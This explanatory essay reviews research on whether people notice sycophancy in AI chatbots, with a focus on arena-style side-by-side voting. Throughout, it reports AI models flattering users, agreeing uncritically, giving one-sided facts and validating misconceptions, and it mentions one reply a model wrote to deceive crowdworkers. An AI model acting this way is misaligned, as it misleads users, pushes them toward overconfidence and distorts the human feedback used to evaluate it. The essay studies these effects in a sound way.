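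People may be less critical of a chatbot that is biased in their favour. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The researchers think the sycophantic chatbots affected people's attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, and that people enjoyed them because they felt validated. Someone could check every fact in such a conversation, find no errors, and still not notice what the chatbot had left out.

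In battles about opinions and personal disputes, a voter who sees agreement as neutral may choose the flattering answer because it seems fairer. Asking such voters to judge impartially might not change their votes.

General distrust of AI doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less when they thought AI had written it, but a sycophantic reply influenced their judgement about as much either way. Those who considered the adviser more objective were affected more.

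Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the project, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them. The team was surprised that users did not realise how this affected them. That fits the experience of Bo's students, most of whom did not notice that the chatbot was sycophantic, even if they had encountered others like it.

### When people do notice

People do much better when asked directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read a conversation between a person and a chatbot that had been instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the person's view. They then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Showed excessive flattery" and "Disagreed with A's points", where A was the person.

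Participants rated the flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the challenging ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher sycophancy rating than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. Each participant read only one conversation, so the ratings did not depend on comparing the two kinds of chatbot side by side.

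The task was easier than noticing sycophancy in everyday use because the chatbots' instructions pushed them towards opposite extremes and the conversations were about someone else's problems. Some of the statements also require little judgement. For example, a reader can see that a chatbot never disagreed without deciding whether it should have. Still, the result is strong evidence that people can recognise some flattery.

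Rehani and colleagues divided sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants who saw more obsequiousness tended to think worse of the chatbot, while those who saw more excitement tended to think better of it. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations. A developer could therefore lose approval by adding compliments but lose little by having the model agree uncritically with users.

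Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people liked a chatbot less when it was more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot for some decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic for others.

The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last result is weaker (p < 0.10).

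This does not prove that participants recognised the flattery. Answers that mostly support one side have less room for other useful information, so participants may have noticed only that the chatbot was unhelpful. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that it offered enough information to outweigh its bias.

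The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and the modified one was far more sycophantic. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that people like best. The ratings in Naveed and Fain's study fit this idea, since people preferred the default to a less agreeable version but did not prefer more sycophantic versions to the default. If the idea is right, arena voters might punish a grossly flattering model and still reward ordinary models for being too agreeable.

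Outside the laboratory, many people complain about flattery unprompted. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They describe four ways users recognised sycophancy.

Some users noticed stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of every reply. Others relied on what they already knew. One user deliberately suggested weak business ideas to ChatGPT and found that it approved of them all. Others compared its replies with those of rival chatbots, search results or books. The last group noticed that its answers contradicted each other when they reworded a question.

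The forum posts can show how people catch sycophancy, but not how common such vigilance is. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using 73 keywords related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had already noticed it. Those who had been flattered without realising it had no reason to post.

Most of these methods would be hard to use in an arena, where people rarely talk to one anonymous model long enough to notice stock phrases or contradictions. Testing a chatbot with a bad idea works only if the user knows the idea is bad. Comparing answers is the exception, because an arena automatically shows a second answer.

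Some of the Reddit users also wanted validation, especially those who were isolated or coping with trauma. They recognised that the chatbot was agreeable and valued it for that, so if someone like them voted for a comforting answer, it would not mean they had missed the flattery.

### One chatbot at a time

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) overstated the problem in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* when they criticized research on sycophancy for not evaluating human perception, given the experiments by Sharma, Bo and Cheng and their colleagues. But the experiments with people mostly show them one chatbot at a time, and many measure whether people like the chatbot instead of whether they notice anything wrong.

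An arena makes comparison much easier. If a voter reads praise for a business plan in one answer and reads in the other that the plan's costs exceed its income, the voter does not have to think of the objection alone. Bo's students used two chatbots, but one after the other and on different programs, so they never saw an agreeable answer next to one that corrected it.

The same researchers ran a small side-by-side comparison to check that their chatbots behaved as intended. A machine-learning expert from outside the team judged the two chatbots' answers to the same questions without knowing which chatbot had written which. On questions that contained a misconception, the expert rated the agreeable chatbot more validating 77% of the time, the corrective one more validating 3% of the time, and the two equal otherwise. The expert rated the corrective chatbot more accurate 83% of the time and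 the agreeable one more accurate 7% of the time.

Only 29% of the students noticed the sycophancy in the same pair of chatbots. The layout may explain part of that difference, but the expert also knew the subject, was told to look for validation and accuracy, and had not written the questions. The comparison used 15 questions with misconceptions and one expert, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

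Sharma and colleagues came closer to an arena vote by asking ordinary crowdworkers which of two replies was better. The crowdworkers often chose the correction, even over a reply that a model had written to deceive them. But they were judging someone else's belief. Seeing both answers could make a person who holds the belief doubt it when they otherwise wouldn't have, or it could make the correction look biased beside an answer that seems fair because it agrees with them.

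In real Arena votes, the person who made the claim chooses between the answers. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, answers that wrongly went along with the user won slightly more often than they lost. But nobody asked those voters whether they had noticed the problem.
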